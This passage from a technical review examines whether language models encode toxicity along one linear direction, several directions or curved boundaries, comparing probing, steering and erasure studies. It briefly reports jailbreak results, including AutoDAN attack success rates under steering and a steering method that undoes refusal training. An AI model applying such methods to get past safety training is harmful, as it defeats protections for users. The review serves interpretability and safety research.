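*Redefining Experts*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), finds several directions in another way. Their method, EigenShift, decomposes the output matrix W, which turns the final activation h into a score for every word:

Wh = Σ σ_i u_i (v_i · h)

The vectors v_i are perpendicular directions in activation space, u_i is the pattern of word scores that direction i produces, and σ_i is its strength. For each direction, Shaik and colleagues measure how much higher the average of v_i · h is before toxic words than before non-toxic words. They then reduce σ_i for the directions with the largest differences, which they call choices of the model.

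This lowered the rate of toxic output from 11.13% to 4.71% in LLaMA-2, though perplexity rose from 6.23 to 9.84. In MPT-7B, another open model, toxicity fell further, from 11.13% to 2.33%, and perplexity rose only from 6.8 to 6.9. In GPT-2 XL, toxicity fell only slightly, from 8.80% to 8.01%.

These results are compatible with a single toxicity direction. Because averaging is linear, the difference for direction i is v_i · d, where d is the difference of means. The method therefore starts with one vector and splits it along axes determined by the output matrix, as a map grid splits a north-easterly arrow into northerly and easterly parts. The cut-off determines how many axes count as toxic. With 4,096 axes, a cut-off at the 99.9th percentile selects about four, and one at the 90th selects about 410.

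Shaik and colleagues also argue that detecting and generating toxicity use different subspaces, because their edit reduces toxic generation without affecting detection. But the edit changes only the output matrix, which comes after every layer a probe could examine. The activations for a given text therefore stay the same, and detection would be unaffected even if both used the same subspace.

### Whether the direction rotates with depth

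The most direct evidence that the direction changes comes from research on unlearning, which is fine-tuning a model to remove a behaviour or knowledge. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on human toxicity labels at multiple layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using the activation at each text's last token. They then compared the probes' weight vectors across layers. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar vectors, and late layers were more similar to one another, but most pairs had cosines below 0.5, especially in the early layers. They conclude that toxicity "rotates substantially across depth" and that no single direction describes it throughout the model.

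A vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the local toxicity direction is a poor substitute for it in steering. The angle between them is 60 degrees, so only half the vector's length lies along the local direction. To change the local probe's score as much as the local vector would, a researcher must double the steering strength. The activations then also move perpendicular to the local direction, 1.7 times as far as they move along it, with unknown effects on the text.

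Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are still far from unrelated. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.5 is about thirty times that standard deviation. But a cosine "below 0.5" could be 0.45, which would mean that two layers share a lot, or 0.02, which would mean that they share almost nothing.

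The weights can rotate even when the difference of means d stays the same, because the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d and so also depend on the covariance Σ of the activations. Suppose d is (1, 1) at two layers. At one layer, the activations within each class have a variance of 1 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second, and at the other layer these variances are swapped. The best weights are then (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), which have a cosine of 0.47.

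Estimation error also lowers the cosines. A probe with 4,096 weights can classify well even if many of those weights are poorly determined, so two probes trained on different halves of the data at the same layer would also have a cosine below 1. Atil and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the rotation comes from depth.

The direction also depends on which tokens it is computed from. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) studies harmful requests, not toxic language, but the problem it identifies is general. It compares a direction computed from a prompt's last token with one computed from the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens. Both separate harmful from benign prompts, yet they are nearly perpendicular at the same layer, and removing the last-token direction leaves the other almost intact. A low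 cosine between two directions is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the concept differently.

### Directions that layers share

Other measurements show much more agreement between layers. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the MLP outputs of GPT-2-medium on paired toxic and non-toxic sentences, and extracted the main directions of the differences at each layer. They ranked the directions from all layers by how many of their nearest words appear on a list of bad words. The top five came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21, and had pairwise cosines close to 1.

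The ranking exaggerates this agreement, because directions that point towards the same swear words tend to resemble each other. In a later paper, *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) also compared directions across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The directions at layers 20 and 21 were nearly identical, but many other pairs were less similar. At the first and last layers, the main direction had no obvious link to toxic words. They conclude that the model has a global toxic subspace, made up of several directions that its layers share.

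One of their arguments for this is weak. They took the average activation for harmless Wikipedia sentences at an early and a late layer, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and found that the nearest words had become obscenities at both depths. But they compared the shifted activation with the word vectors directly, without running the remaining layers. Its score for a word w is

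e_w · x + 100 e_w · d

where e_w is the word's output vector. The second term is the same at every layer. If it is large enough, the nearest words will be those of d wherever it is added, even if the layer makes no use of that direction.

Their suppression experiment is more informative. They switched off the 500 value vectors closest to a linear toxicity probe, and toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2-medium and 0.04 in Qwen3. The remaining neurons can evidently produce toxic text on their own. This is evidence against toxicity coming from a small set of neurons, but not necessarily against a single toxicity direction, since many neurons with weak components along one direction can have a large combined effect.

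*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also finds continuity across layers. It predicts a toxicity probe's scores from individual features of the model's activations, with rank correlations above 0.66 at all layers and a peak of 0.86 at layer 10. A few early-layer features that respond to derogatory words account for much of the prediction throughout the network. An early signal like this can persist in the residual stream even if the probe's weights rotate, because the weights also depend on the surrounding activity, which later layers change.

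Interventions might show whether toxicity's directions change from layer to layer, but so far they have not separated the effect of the direction from the effect of the layer. Cho and colleagues trained their five vectors on the last of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers and also tried applying them at earlier layers. Toxicity was 0.415 without steering, and fell to 0.356 with steering at the first layer, 0.309 at layer 12 and 0.164 at layer 24. Steering may have less effect at earlier layers because a last-layer vector points the wrong way there, or because later layers undo the change.

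Atil and colleagues fine-tuned their models to make toxic activations perpendicular to each layer's own probe, at nine layers spread across the network. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24% across four models, compared with 2% to 3% when they reused an objective meant for dangerous knowledge. In Llama, changing one or two layers had little effect, and groups of three or more did better on average. These results favour intervening at several layers, but showing that the layers need different directions would require repeating the experiment with one shared vector at the same nine layers.

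### Whether one shared component is enough

Defenders of a single direction can accept all these vectors and still argue that one is enough for control. Suppose that the vector for category k is

w_k = a_k s + r_k

where s is a direction common to all categories and r_k is specific to one. Subtracting s lowers the score of every category with a positive a_k. If the shared part is large in all of them, one vector can control them together, even though probes can still tell the categories apart by their r_k.

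The largest test of this idea concerns harmfulness, not toxicity. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeated most of the work on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, and mainly probed the output of the attention blocks. In all but one of Llama's layers, the 55 probes were nearly identical, and a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of their weight vectors. If the vectors have equal lengths and all pairs have the same cosine c, that share is (1 + 54c)/55, so reaching 95% takes a cosine of about 0.95.

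The toxicity vectors in GPT-2 Large are much less alike. The cosines that Cho and colleagues report before adding their penalty imply that one direction accounts for about half of the squared length of their five vectors. If the five were perpendicular, it would account for 20%. But the two groups trained their probes differently. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the categories apart, which favours what is distinctive about each. Shah and colleagues trained each probe to separate one category from ordinary instructions, which favours whatever the harmful requests have in common, including their source and style.

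This is a serious concern because there were only ten prompts per category and ten harmless ones. In Llama's residual stream, the probes averaged 0.89 accuracy on held-out data of the same kind but 0.60 on harmful requests and school mathematics problems from other datasets, where guessing gives 0.5. The shared direction may partly distinguish one dataset from another. Shah and colleagues also removed each attention-output probe's direction and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probes still averaged about 0.87 accuracy, down from 0.90. One direction per category evidently did not capture everything that separated the prompts, though with so few prompts, some of what remained may have been incidental.

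They then compared removing all 55 directions with removing only the dominant one. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that the models answered safely.

| Model and activations | Unchanged | All 55 directions removed | Dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention output | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| Llama, residual stream | 89 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen, attention output | 92 | 94 | 92 |

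The differences amount to a few prompts, too few to favour either method. Steering along the dominant direction had a larger effect. In Llama's attention outputs, it made all 100 answers safe at the best setting, with a small loss of general ability. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a harmful prompt, from 94% to 50%. In the residual stream, the share of safe answers varied widely with steering strength and never exceeded about 92%. In Qwen, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. One shared direction can therefore have a large effect in one model and one type of activation. Shah and colleagues did not steer with the whole subspace, so it is unclear whether more directions would have worked better.

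For toxicity, the argument for one shared vector is only partly convincing. The single probe in GPT-2 Large reduced toxicity in all four categories, as we would expect if the categories shared a component, but for identity hate and threats it left more than twice as much toxicity as the five vectors did. Its training data had sixteen times as many insults as threats, so it may be a poor estimate of the shared direction. Cho and colleagues also subtracted a weighted sum of all five vectors, which brought toxicity to 0.106, close to the 0.089 from choosing the nearest vector. But they recomputed the weights at every token, so the combined vector kept changing. A fairer test would use one fixed vector that gives each category equal weight.

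## The case that toxicity is partly encoded non-linearly

The methods so far, whether they assume one toxicity direction or several, detect toxicity with weighted sums and change it mostly by adding vectors. Some researchers use curved boundaries and curved paths instead, and often report better results. If they are right, linear methods miss part of the signal. The linear results could still hold, since a linear probe can detect most toxic text even if a non-linear probe detects more.

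The evidence comes from experiments on detection, steering and erasure, and much of it concerns concepts other than toxicity. The largest detection study is about harmful requests. The main test of curved steering covers traits such as humour and power-seeking, and the trait closest to toxicity is rudeness.

### Polynomial probes for harmful requests

A linear probe weighs each entry of the activation vector separately, so it cannot use the product of two entries as evidence. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products with what they call truncated polynomial classifiers. For an activation z, averaged over a prompt's tokens, a classifier of degree N computes

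s = w_0 + w_1 · z + Σ_(k=2…N) Σ_(r=1…R) λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r) · z)^k

and labels the prompt harmful if s is above zero. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. At degree 2, each further term projects z onto a direction u and squares the result, which brings in the products of all pairs of entries. Degree 3 brings in triples, and so on. A separate weight for every pair would take about 29 million weights in Gemma-3-27B, so Oldfield and colleagues use 64 directions per degree, or about 344,000 weights. The full classifier of degree 5 has 1.38 million, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

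The linear probe is trained first and frozen, then the quadratic term is trained to correct its errors, and each higher-degree term is added in the same way. Stopping after the first degree therefore gives exactly the linear probe, so comparing it with higher degrees gives a clean estimate of the linearity gap.

The probe is trained and tested on prompts from WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safety measures, so the concept being probed is harmfulness. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. A perfect score is 100.

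| Model | Linear probe, test | MLP probe, test | Polynomial, test | Polynomial's gain over linear, test | Same gain, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | +0.83 | +0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | +1.35 | +0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | +1.24 | +2.08 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | +0.04 | +1.85 |

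The polynomial probe beats the linear probe in every model, but only slightly. The test set has only about 1,700 prompts, so one point corresponds to about 15 to 20 of them. The validation gains are more reliable because they rest on about 17,000 prompts held back from the training data. In Qwen, the polynomial probe closed 44% of the gap between the linear probe and a perfect score on validation, but almost none of it on the test set. Qwen's activations evidently contain non-linear information about the labels, but it seems specific to how this dataset was put together.

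Uneven tuning is a less likely explanation. Oldfield and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for the non-linear probes and six for the linear one, but the linear probe is a logistic regression, which has little to tune because it has a single best solution for each penalty strength.

The choice of layer matters more. The table uses layer 16 for Llama-3.2-3B, the better of two layers tried. In a wider search, both probes did best on validation at layer 12, where the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test set and the polynomial probe scored 84.78. The test gap is only 0.16 points at layer 12, compared with more than a point at layer 16. The validation gap at layer 12 is still 1.73 points, so the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar prompts also appears here.

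Oldfield and colleagues nearly matched the full polynomial's performance by using the higher-degree terms only for prompts on which the lower-degree terms gave an uncertain classification. This took only slightly more compute on average than the linear probe, so the linear part is enough to classify most prompts. In their degree-2 analysis, a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb scored 18.11. The most influential pairs of entries contributed 0.005 each, so the non-linear part of the score does not depend on a few strong interactions.

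### From harmful requests to toxic prompts

Oldfield and colleagues also tested their Gemma probes, without retraining, on ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 real user prompts to AI systems, about 7% of them labeled toxic. F1 was 46.3 for the linear probe, 53.0 for an MLP and 57.7 for the polynomial. The gap is much larger than on WildGuardMix, but F1 exaggerates it because toxic prompts are so rare that most flagged prompts are not toxic. The polynomial caught 82% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others, compared with 79% and 12.5% for the linear probe.

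A badly placed threshold cannot explain this difference, because raising the linear probe's threshold would reduce its false alarms but make it catch even fewer toxic prompts. However, part of the difference may come from the choice of layer. These probes read layer 40, where the linear probe scored 86.86 on WildGuardMix, compared with 88.03 at layer 32.

ToxicChat's labels also differ from those used in most work on toxicity directions. For example, a prompt asking for a paragraph with "excessive profanity" on why drinking before skydiving is a bad idea is labeled harmless. The labels seem to reflect whether a prompt is acceptable, which is somewhere between toxicity and harmfulness.

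Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, trained probes on ToxicChat itself. Their non-linear method, the recursive feature machine, starts with kernel regression, which scores a new activation z by its similarity to the training activations x_i:

f(z) = Σ α_i K(z, x_i), where K(z, x) = exp(−√((z − x)ᵀ M (z − x)) / L)

Fitting chooses the α_i to match the labels. The constant L determines how fast similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards that distance. At first all directions count equally. The method then takes the gradient of f at each training activation, meaning the direction in which the score rises fastest, and computes

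M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

This is the average gradient outer product. The method then refits f with the new M, which gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the score. After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction along which the score is most sensitive.

The method therefore uses a nonlinear predictor to find a direction. In the earlier example, harmless texts are at 0, crude abuse is at +2 and icy contempt is at −2. The function f(x) = x²/4 scores harmless texts 0 and toxic texts 1. Its gradient is x/2, which is 1 for crude abuse, −1 for contempt and 0 for harmless texts. These gradients average zero, but their squares average 0.5, so the method finds the axis that the difference of means could not detect.

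The vector locates the information but doesn't determine which way to steer. Beaglehole and colleagues choose the vector's sign by the correlation between texts' positions along it and their labels, which is zero in this example. Pushing along the vector still cannot reduce toxicity consistently.

On ToxicChat, the non-linear method gave no consistent advantage. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

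| Probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, linear regression | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.672 |
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 0.609 | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| Best single layer, recursive feature machine | 0.566 | 0.686 | 0.627 |
| All layers, linear regression throughout | 0.687 | 0.754 | 0.710 |
| All layers, linear directions combined non-linearly | 0.729 | 0.749 | 0.701 |
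| All layers, recursive feature machine throughout | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.705 |

At the best single layer, linear regression beats the recursive feature machine in all three models. Some of the gap may arise because Beaglehole and colleagues kept only one direction per layer for this dataset, which discards much of what a curved predictor can learn. Still, if a large part of toxicity were readable only with a curved boundary, one would expect the recursive feature machine to do better than linear regression.

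Combining layers helped every model, with or without non-linear methods. The only clear gain from a non-linear method was in the smaller Llama, where a recursive feature machine that combined linear scores from different layers raised performance from 0.687 to 0.729. This could reflect an interaction between layers, but it isn't evidence of non-linear encoding within a single layer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, linear regression alone reached 0.754, close to the 0.772 of a classifier that other researchers fine-tuned for ToxicChat.

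The results differ for harmful requests. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the best single-layer recursive feature machine scored 0.814 in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.783 for the better linear probe, and 0.850 in Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.731. In Gemma, it tied with logistic regression. These scores look unstable, though. Linear regression fell from 0.783 in the smaller Llama to 0.669 in the larger one, and Beaglehole and colleagues had only the benchmark's validation set for both training and tuning. They present their findings as further evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, since one fixed vector per layer was enough to steer many of the concepts they tried.

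### Steering along curved paths

If activations lie on a curved surface, adding a long enough vector takes them off it. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, try to follow the surface with polynomial kernel PCA. Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. The kernel version does the same after implicitly adding products of entries, through the similarity function

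k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)^p, with p = 2 or 3

A straight line in the resulting coordinates corresponds to a curve in the original space, except when p = 1, where it stays straight. To steer, the method maps the current activation into these coordinates and adds a multiple of the difference between the two class means there. It then approximately maps the result back to the original space and restores any part of the activation that the coordinates did not capture.

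Raval and colleagues tested eight traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows of the table show how many percentage points the probability of choosing an answer that matches the trait rose. The last four show how much a judge model's score, out of 100, rose.

| Trait | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
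| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61.0 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90.0 | 90.0 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85.0 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

For rudeness, the straight path worked more than three times as well as the curved path in Llama, but the curved path worked better in Phi. Phi's reported average rise of 100 points is hard to take literally, because every reply would have to go from 0 to 100. Rudeness here means bluntness that borders on aggression. One training reply gives sound advice on preventing ankle sprains, then tells the reader that anyone who skips a step deserves a sprain. Few raters would call that hateful or threatening, so neither result provides much evidence about toxicity in general.

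To test whether curvature explains the gains, Raval and colleagues first created artificial data with two classes on separate patches of a sphere. The two methods performed about equally on a large, nearly flat sphere, but the curved method did better on small, strongly curved ones, where straight steps left the surface.

In language models they estimate curvature with variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few coordinates and then rebuild them. For 500 random pairs of activations they compute

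R = (shortest path along the learned surface) / (straight-line distance between the compressed points)

and treat values away from 1 as evidence that the space is not flat. Their main plots cover self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and accepting correction, with R often well above 1 and different for different traits.

Factors other than curvature can raise the ratio R. It divides a length in activation space by a length in compressed coordinates, so a flat decoder that doubled every distance would give R = 2 unless the researchers corrected for scale. The method also lengthens paths where the autoencoders disagree, so sparse data can raise R. Even with a perfect measure of curvature, the link to steering would be uncertain for rudeness and the other tone traits, because those plots leave them out.

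A concept can also be easy to read linearly when it lies on a curved surface. In the artificial data, for example, a flat boundary can easily separate two distant patches of the sphere. Curveball steering therefore bears on the claim about steering, and even if it succeeds, a linear probe could still read the same trait perfectly.

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) push each activation towards nearby examples of the wanted behaviour and away from nearby examples of the unwanted one, so the direction of the push depends on where the activation is. In theory, this can work even when both sets of examples have the same mean, as with crude abuse and icy contempt. Their tests on language models included refusal. In Gemma and Qwen, the method broke the models' safety training more often than adding a vector did, and in Llama about equally often.

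### Erasing a concept and steering away from it

Erasure is a stricter test than steering. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts toxic and harmless texts by the same amount, so a newly trained probe can separate them exactly as well as before. To erase toxicity, a method has to remove the difference between the two groups. Linear erasure methods guarantee at most that no linear probe can recover the label, so a non-linear probe may still recover it.

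Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to block both kinds of probe. They train an encoder e that turns an activation x into a new representation z, and a decoder d that rebuilds x from z and the concept label c. The training loss is

L = mean ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence, whether linear or non-linear. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if z and c are independent. The first term makes z keep the information the decoder needs. z can leave out the label because the decoder already receives it. If both terms reached zero, z would hold everything in the activation except the concept.

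The main erasure experiments concern gender and race. One experiment used activations from BERT, an older language model, for short biographies. Erasure reduced the accuracy of gender classifiers to about 56%, close to chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession among 28 options 74% of the time. With the best competing method, profession accuracy was 61% at a similar level of erasure. The theory assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, which is doubtful for toxicity because abuse comes with particular words and topics.

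If a non-linear probe can still detect toxicity after linear erasure, that is evidence that information about toxicity remains, but it doesn't establish that the model originally encoded it non-linearly. An encoding along several linear directions would explain the result equally well. In the earlier example, where insults and threats lie on separate axes, deleting one direction from a linear encoding can leave a pattern that only a non-linear probe can find.

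For toxicity, Simai and colleagues used the decoder for steering. At the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, they rebuilt each activation h once with the label "toxic" and once with "non-toxic", and added the difference:

h′ = h + β [d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)]

The shift depends on h, whereas an added vector is the same for every h and, at the last layer, works much like a fixed penalty on each word. The decoder can penalise a word in one context but not in another, which should help with words that are abusive only in some sentences.

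The comparison used RealToxicityPrompts, at settings that kept the continuations about equally similar to the prompts. MiMiC, one of the alternatives, is an affine map that matches the mean and covariance of toxic activations to those of non-toxic ones. Without steering, toxicity was 0.163 and perplexity was 3.44.

| Strength of steering | Added vector: toxicity / perplexity | Affine map: toxicity / perplexity | Non-linear decoder: toxicity / perplexity |
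|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.076 / 4.03 | 0.078 / 3.94 | 0.074 / 3.81 |
| Medium | 0.047 / 4.98 | 0.034 / 5.28 | 0.037 / 4.77 |
| Strong | 0.029 / 6.60 | 0.018 / 7.66 | 0.018 / 6.86 |

With mild steering, the added vector, the affine map and the decoder all roughly halve toxicity. The added vector falls behind as the strength increases. At the strongest setting it removes 82% of toxicity, while the decoder and the affine map each remove 89%. The affine map has no curvature, so the added vector does worse mostly because it corrects only the average of the activations and not their spread. The decoder's advantage over the affine map is in fluency, with 3% to 10% lower perplexity. This may be due to curved structure, or to the decoder having been trained to reproduce realistic activations.

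### Curved encoding or many straight directions

A linearity gap can survive new data and careful tuning even if toxicity isn't encoded along a curve. Suppose toxicity has ten subtypes, each with its own axis. Harmless texts have noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every axis, and toxic texts have the same noise plus a shift of 4 along the axis of their subtype. A linear probe for any one subtype then has an AUROC above 0.99.

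A single linear probe for all ten subtypes has to add up their axes. A toxic text raises the total by 4, but the combined noise from the ten axes has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so the AUROC drops to 0.81. A simple non-linear rule that takes the largest of the ten coordinates reaches about 0.98 because it ignores most of the noise from the other nine. The linearity gap is 17 points, even though each subtype has its own linear direction.

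Oldfield and colleagues' polynomials can learn this rule approximately. With ten directions, the fifth-degree term can compute x_1⁵ + … + x_10⁵, a sum dominated by the largest coordinate. A polynomial with only one direction per degree cannot compute this sum, and they found that such polynomials often did no better than the linear probe. In the example with crude abuse and icy contempt, by contrast, one squared term would have closed the whole gap.

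The results by category are also consistent with partly non-linear encoding. In Gemma at layer 40, the polynomial's accuracy was almost 10 points higher than the linear probe's on requests that involve stereotypes and discrimination, and the gap was similar on requests for private information about individuals. The overall gain was only 1.6 F1 points. A single linear probe may work well for common kinds of harmful request but poorly for these two.

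The less similar the directions for different subtypes of toxicity are, the more room there is for non-linear encoding. Shah and colleagues' 55 probes for kinds of harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B were nearly identical, so adding them up would lose little. The five toxicity vectors that Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 Large overlapped much less, so a mixture of subtypes could produce a noticeable gap in that model.

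Researchers could test whether toxicity is encoded non-linearly or along several linear directions, one for each subtype. They could train a linear probe for each subtype at the same layer, take the highest probe score for each text, and compare the result with an MLP trained on the same data. If the combined probes matched the MLP, toxicity would have several linear directions and no detectable non-linearity. If the MLP still did better, either the subtypes were too coarse, or some kinds of toxic text lie between harmless ones in activation space, where no single threshold can isolate them.

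## Whether probes read toxicity or the words and topics that go with it

The evidence on whether toxicity has one direction, several directions or a curved boundary comes largely from probes, and a probe can score well without detecting toxicity. It learns whatever separates toxic from non-toxic texts in its training data. If the toxic texts contain more swear words, or are more often about politics, a probe that detects swearing or politics will classify most of them correctly. A linear probe may then do well because swear words are easy to detect, and a non-linear probe may do better because it has memorised more of them.

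### Control tasks and selectivity

One check for memorisation is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 and Li and Subramani apply to modern models. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones:

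Sel = Acc_real − Acc_control

The corrected linearity gap compares selectivity instead of accuracy:

Gap = Sel_nonlin − Sel_lin

Suppose a linear probe gets 88% of the real labels and 58% of the random ones right, while an MLP gets 91% and 70%. The MLP leads by 3 points on the real labels, but its selectivity (real-label accuracy minus random-label accuracy) is 9 points lower, at 21 against 30. The MLP is much better at memorising random labels and only slightly better at the real task, so its lead is poor evidence that toxicity is encoded non-linearly.

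Li and Subramani found this pattern when they trained probes to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". The MLPs were slightly more accurate than the linear probes at most depths, but their selectivity, which is accuracy minus accuracy on random labels, was consistently lower. Selectivity was close to zero for both kinds of probe, so both did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones. For word endings, such as plurals and past tenses, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

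The correction doesn't carry over directly to toxicity. It relies on words recurring, so that a label memorised in training is useful again at test time, but most comments occur only once. If each comment had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of held-out comments. Both probes would score about 50%, and subtracting 50 points from each one's toxicity accuracy wouldn't change the gap between them. A control for toxicity needs labels attached to something that recurs. For example, a researcher could give random labels to a few hundred words and label each comment by the rarest of them that it contains. If the MLP's lead on this task were as large as its lead on toxicity, memorising words could explain both.

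The way researchers choose their probes can also inflate a raw gap. Simai and colleagues train each MLP probe three times from different starting points and report the highest accuracy. This is sensible when testing erasure, where the probe should be the strongest possible adversary. When measuring a linearity gap, it would favour the MLP, because logistic regression reaches the same solution every time and gains nothing from picking the best of several runs.

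Label errors can also make a gap misleadingly small. Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on a test set where 4% of the labels are wrong. A probe that classified toxicity perfectly would score 96%, so the largest gap we could expect is one percentage point.

Easy examples have a similar effect. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmless texts and 1,000 toxic ones, and 900 of the toxic texts contain an obvious slur. A linear probe that correctly classifies all the harmless texts, all the texts with slurs and half of the 100 toxic texts without slurs scores 97.5%. An MLP that does the same but gets 90 of those 100 right scores 99.5%. The gap is 2 points overall but 40 points on toxic texts without slurs. A gap near zero on a typical set of online comments may therefore reflect how easy the comments are to classify more than how the model represents toxicity.

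### What a toxicity probe in Gemma responds to

A linear probe can be a word list in disguise. Many toxicity probes take the average of a text's activations over its tokens. Where the text enters the network, each token t is represented by a fixed embedding e_t (leaving aside information about word order), so for a text of n tokens the probe's score is

w · (1/n) Σ e_t + b = (1/n) Σ (w · e_t) + b

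When a linear probe w reads the token embeddings, each token t contributes the same amount, w · e_t, in every context. Toxicity could be linearly readable here, before the model has done any computation. Later layers add context, but a probe there can still rely on this early signal.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces what a linear toxicity probe relies on in Gemma-2-2B. The probe is the difference between the mean activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences, taken at each sentence's last token, so attention must first carry information there from earlier words. The data are 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic sentences from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences paired with polite rewrites. At layer 22, the probe classifies 90.0% of held-out sentences correctly.

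To explain the probe's scores, the study replaces Gemma's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the MLPs' output as a sum of features, few of which are active at once. It then traces which features raise the probe's score. For 100 prompts, it records which features are present and fits a regression that predicts the probe's margin (how far the score is above or below the threshold).

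The close match between predicted and actual scores described earlier comes mostly from two features in the first layer. One responds to derogatory words about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to expletives and slurs. Each is present in about half of the prompts and, when present, shifts the predicted margin by more than 17 points, enough to change the margin's sign.

The same method explains other probes less well. For truthfulness, the rank correlation between predicted and actual margins peaks at 0.66, compared with 0.86 for toxicity. The regression accounts for at most 23% of the variation in the probe's scores for sentiment in film reviews, and at most 14% for multi-step reasoning. Yet the reasoning probe's accuracy is 87.6%, almost as high as the toxicity probe's, so two probes can be similarly accurate even though only one depends on a handful of word detectors.

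The dataset probably contributes to this result. According to the study, ParaDetox rules out topical keywords as an explanation, because both sentences in a pair have the same topic. But the polite rewrite removes the rude words, so they are the most obvious difference between the classes. ParaDetox also probably contains few sentences whose contempt lies in what they assert, because nobody can make those polite without changing their meaning. Training on these pairs therefore does little to make a probe detect anything beyond rude words, even if Gemma represents more.

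The description of the second feature is also doubtful. The feature appears in 87 of the 100 film reviews used for the sentiment probe, with nearly the same activation in positive and negative reviews, and the study describes it there as a marker of reviewers' writing style. A feature that common in film reviews can't respond only to slurs. It may respond strongly to slurs and weakly to reviews, but the regression uses only its presence, not its strength. The case that the probe relies on words is therefore stronger for the feature that responds to insults about intelligence.

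The study also removes features to test whether the probe and the model's next-word prediction depend on the same ones. The table shows the results for toxicity at layer 22, where the average probe score was 102.5 before any removal.

| Features removed | Approximate number | Probe score afterwards | Prompts whose most likely next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traced only from the probe | 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
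| Traced only from the next token | 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| Traced from both | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* concludes that detecting toxicity and generating text use separable mechanisms. The first two rows support this, but the separation looks so clean partly because they exclude every feature used for both. These shared features matter at least as much to the probe as the exclusive ones. A changed next token also isn't necessarily less toxic. Still, the model can lose more than half of the signal that a probe reads without changing its next token, so a good probe may be a poor guide to what steering should change.

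### How much the topic reveals

A probe can also use topic as a shortcut. Online arguments about immigration attract more abuse than recipes do, so a probe that only recognised immigration would beat chance. Simai and colleagues measured how well topic predicts toxicity in RealToxicityPrompts. They kept openings that scored at least 0.5 or at most 0.25 for toxicity, balanced the two classes, and used a separate language model to sort the openings into 20 clusters of similar meaning. An opening's cluster alone predicted its toxicity label 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

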